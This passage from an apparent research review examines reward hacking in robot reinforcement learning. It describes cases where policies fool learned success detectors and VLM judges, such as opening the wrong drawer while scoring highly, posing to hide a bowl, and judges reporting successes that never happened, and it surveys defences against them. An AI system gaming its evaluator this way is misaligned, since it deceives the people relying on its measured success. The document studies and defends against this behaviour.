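Here $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ is the rise in score under the detector used in training, and $\Delta_{\text{panel}}$ is the change in score under a panel of judges not used in training. A ratio of 1 means that both scores rise by the same amount. In the bowl example, $\Delta_{\text{proxy}}$ is 0.13. If judges with a second camera score the starting policy at 0.72 and the posing policy at 0.02, $\Delta_{\text{panel}}$ is −0.70 and the ratio is −0.70/0.13, or about −5.4.

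Optimisation can also invalidate a detector's statistical guarantee. Conformal prediction, for example, uses rollouts with known outcomes to add a margin of error to a score, so that the true outcome falls within the margin in, say, 95% of later cases. This holds only if the later rollouts come from the same distribution as the earlier ones, and training changes that distribution. In the bowl example, a designer could correctly measure that 99.9% of accepted rollouts are successes, but this would fall to 0% once the policy had switched to the pose. Some methods recalibrate continuously, but their guarantee holds only in the long run.

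### The evidence from robots

When Wan and colleagues finished their literature search in early July 2026, the only policies they knew of that exploited a test of the final state were language models. They describe the wider question of how far a robot policy can be optimised against a learned detector as largely undeveloped.

One older robot case comes close to exploiting a predicate. Opryshko and colleagues cite a 2017 block-stacking project in which rewarding the height of a block's bottom face can teach the agent to flip the block instead of stacking it. The reward is a hand-written measurement rather than a yes-or-no test, but the programmer's mistake is of the same kind. SimpleVLA-RL's pushcut is not clear evidence of an exploited predicate, because pushing the can may be a good way to move it.

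The evidence that learned detectors can be exploited is much stronger, though most of it comes from simulation. In one version of the drawer experiment, Luo and colleagues left the diffusion policy's weights unchanged and trained only a selector that chose one of 24 fixed noise inputs. One run with GRPO showed clear reward hacking. The average Robometer score rose from 0.30 to 0.79, but successes fell from 12 to 4 in 64 attempts and wrong-drawer failures rose from 8 to 54. When the simulator supplied the reward instead, the same kind of selector succeeded 54 times.

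It also makes the use of DSRL in RoboReward's robot test less reassuring. DSRL keeps the policy's weights fixed, which limits the policy to movements it can already produce, but those movements included opening the wrong drawer.

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) trained policies from scratch on 40 tasks, six of them on a real arm, with a VLM's estimate of progress as the only reward. With GPT-5 as the judge, the robot reached a 50% success rate on only seven tasks. In most of the failures with GPT-5 and Gemini, estimated progress was high but real success was low. In a manual review of rollouts, the most common error was reporting a success that had not happened, which accounted for 42% of the failures with GPT-5. The VLMs sometimes classified a hidden object as lifted, much like the detector in the bowl example. These results pool simulated and real tasks, so they do not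 show how much of the reward hacking happened on the real arm.

The clearest hardware result again concerns the drawers. Luo and colleagues tested the starting policy and the policy trained with each reward on a real Franka arm, with 120 trials per policy. Wrong-drawer failures rose from 8.3% for the starting policy to 24.2% after training with Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training with the simulator's measurement. The 14.2-point difference between the two rewards has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points. All the training took place in simulation, so the experiment shows that an exploit learned there can carry over to a real robot. It did not test whether policies find exploits when they are trained on real robots.

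Other examples remain hypothetical, including the gripper position that might fool ConRFT's classifier, the bowl behind the plate's rim, and the pose above.

None of these demonstrated cases involves a VLA policy. Assemble-Nut used small networks, the drawer tests used diffusion policies built for one task, and Schroeder and colleagues' policies began with random actions. A fine-tuned VLA policy usually starts with more real successes, so an exploit is less likely to be its main source of reward. But it can also perform many coherent actions on the wrong object. When experimenters changed the instruction or the scene, π0.5 often carried out a familiar task instead of the requested one, which is the kind of failure that Robometer scored highly.

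### Staying near the reference policy

A penalty for leaving the starting policy can keep a rare exploit rare. Treat the choice between placing the bowl and posing as a single decision. By the earlier formula, training with penalty weight $\lambda$ multiplies the odds of the pose by $e^{(0.85-0.72)/\lambda}$:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Share of rollouts with the pose |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% |
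| 0.1 | 0.4% |
| 0.02 | 40% |
| 0.01 | 99.8% |

The penalty holds back good and bad discoveries alike. If a rare way of placing the bowl also earned 0.85, the penalty would hold it back by the same factor. Opryshko and colleagues note that such constraints often reduce performance in general. A penalty also does little against a common exploit. In the drawer task, wrong-drawer failures increased with distance from the starting policy at every checkpoint, so gentler training only delayed them.

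Recap instead limits change through the share of data it tags as positive. If 40% of the data are tagged positive and the policy reproduces the tagged data exactly, no action can become more than 1/0.4 = 2.5 times as common as it was in the full data. An exploit that depends on one decision could then rise from 0.1% to at most 0.25% in the first round and about 0.6% in the second. The stricter threshold for T-shirts and shorts tags only 10% of the data, which raises the limit to a factor of ten per round, so the exploit could reach 10% after two rounds.

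An online policy gradient makes smaller changes but many more of them. If an action's probability rose by a factor of 1.28, SimpleVLA-RL's clipping limit, in every round of updates, it would go from 0.1% to over 50% in 26 rounds. Recap is therefore protected largely because its developers ran so few rounds. These limits are idealised. A trained network can exceed them, and if an exploit requires several unusual decisions, its probability can grow by the per-round factor once for each decision.

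### Human checks, new negatives and second judges

People can spot-check accepted rollouts during training. If the pose has grown to 5% of rollouts, a random sample of 50 accepted ones has about a 95% chance of including it at least once, compared with about 6% when the pose was at its original 0.1%. Spot checks therefore need to continue throughout training, since they will probably miss an exploit while it is rare but catch it as it becomes harmful.

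The person also needs information that the detector doesn't have, because someone who looks at the same camera image may accept the hidden bowl too. A second view or a physical test, such as switching on the assembled computer, would help.

Luo and colleagues propose checking the reward before training. Designers run the starting policy, have people or a simulator label the outcomes, and score every rollout with the proposed reward. If a type of failure scores higher on average than the rollouts it competes with, training will probably make it more common. This prediction held in all nine of their studies, although they made two of the predictions after training. The check took 120 to 512 rollouts, compared with 5,040 for one training run. If an exploit is as rare as the pose, however, 512 rollouts would include an example only about 40% of the time, and 120 only about 11%.

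Designers can add known false positives to the detector's negative examples, as in the later work on VICE. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) points out that a classifier trained only once can be exploited unless its negative examples cover the entire state space.

Schroeder and colleagues show that the choice of failure examples used to train a reward model strongly affects how easily a policy can exploit it. Their model learns from failures made by inserting random actions into simulated demonstrations. When they removed these and kept only videos with reversed segments, reward hacking increased substantially. VLAC also learns about failure from reversed recordings of successes, so it may be vulnerable to the same problem. The full model was harder to exploit, but on many of the tasks where its policies failed, its rewards were too flat or noisy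 for the robot to learn from.

A held-out second judge can reveal that a policy has learned to satisfy only the first, but only if the two judges make different mistakes. On the starting policy's drawer rollouts, RoboReward gave successes and wrong-drawer failures the same average score, 0.95, so it would not have exposed Robometer's error. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar result for language models, in which nine leading judges were worth only about two independent votes.

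For the drawer task, Luo and colleagues also trained a second judge on outcomes labelled by the simulator. From a different starting policy, Robometer alone raised success by 8.4 points and wrong-drawer failures by 3.8. Multiplying its score by the second judge's raised success by 15.5 points and left wrong-drawer failures roughly unchanged. But a judge used in the reward is no longer held out, so the designers need another one to test the result. In *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026) propose auditing outcomes separately and never passing the results to the policy, though they have not yet trained a policy this way.

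Two further defences need no human verdicts during training. For the drawers, Luo and colleagues used the simulator to return every object not named in the instruction to its original position and re-render the images, then scored the new images with Robometer. A robot that had opened only the upper drawer then appeared to have done nothing. On the real arm, wrong-drawer failures were 10.8% with this reward and 24.2% with the ordinary one, while success rates were almost the same. The method requires a simulator and corrects only this kind of error.

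Opryshko and colleagues filter the agent's experience instead. When a new experience brings an unexpected reward, they train one temporary copy of the agent with it and one without it. They discard the experience if the agent's current estimate of return is lower for the copy trained with it. This prevented reward hacking in seven simulated environments, but it required extra computation and an initial dataset free of hacking.

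### Damage, force and side effects

Even a perfect success detector measures only what its criterion specifies. Suppose one policy puts the bowl on the plate in 95% of attempts but cracks the plate in 10%, while another succeeds in 90% and never cracks it. The first policy has the higher success rate, so it earns more reward. But if each cracked plate cancels out $D$ successes, the first policy is worth $0.95 - 0.10D$ successes per attempt and the second 0.90, so the second is better whenever $D$ is above 0.5.

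A rater can fail an attempt for visible damage, as Recap's raters do when the robot spills coffee. Excessive force is harder to label because a memory card pushed in far too hard can look the same on camera as one inserted gently. Some damage, such as wear in the socket, may show only after many insertions.

The drawer experiment shows that rollouts counted as successes can include side effects. Training with Robometer raised the share of rollouts that opened the upper drawer by 15.7 points, but wrong-drawer failures account for only 10.9 of those points. The other 4.8 come from rollouts that counted as successes because the robot also opened the correct middle drawer. Even when the reward was the simulator's measurement, which depended only on the middle drawer, this share rose by 5.0 points, with a 95% interval that only just excludes zero.

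Wan and colleagues report that across benchmarks that test safety separately from success, policies that complete more tasks are not safer. One of these benchmarks, SafeManip, checks recorded simulator rollouts against rules about what must or must not happen over time, and identifies when a violation began and how long it lasted. On a real robot, the same checks would need data from cameras or other sensors instead of the simulator.

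Designers could penalize such violations in the reward, but a crude penalty can stop the robot from learning the task. Luo and colleagues tried withholding the reward whenever an object not named in the instruction moved. This failed on the drawer task because successful attempts also nudged the other drawers. Schaffer and colleagues suggest a narrower rule, in which an emergency stop ends the attempt with a reward of zero.

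Another option is to enforce a limit outside the reward. Wan and colleagues describe a simulated arm that learns next to a moving person. A safety layer allows an action only if the arm could still stop before the person came within its range, and otherwise stops the arm. The layer also improved the learned policy, because collisions no longer ended practice early.
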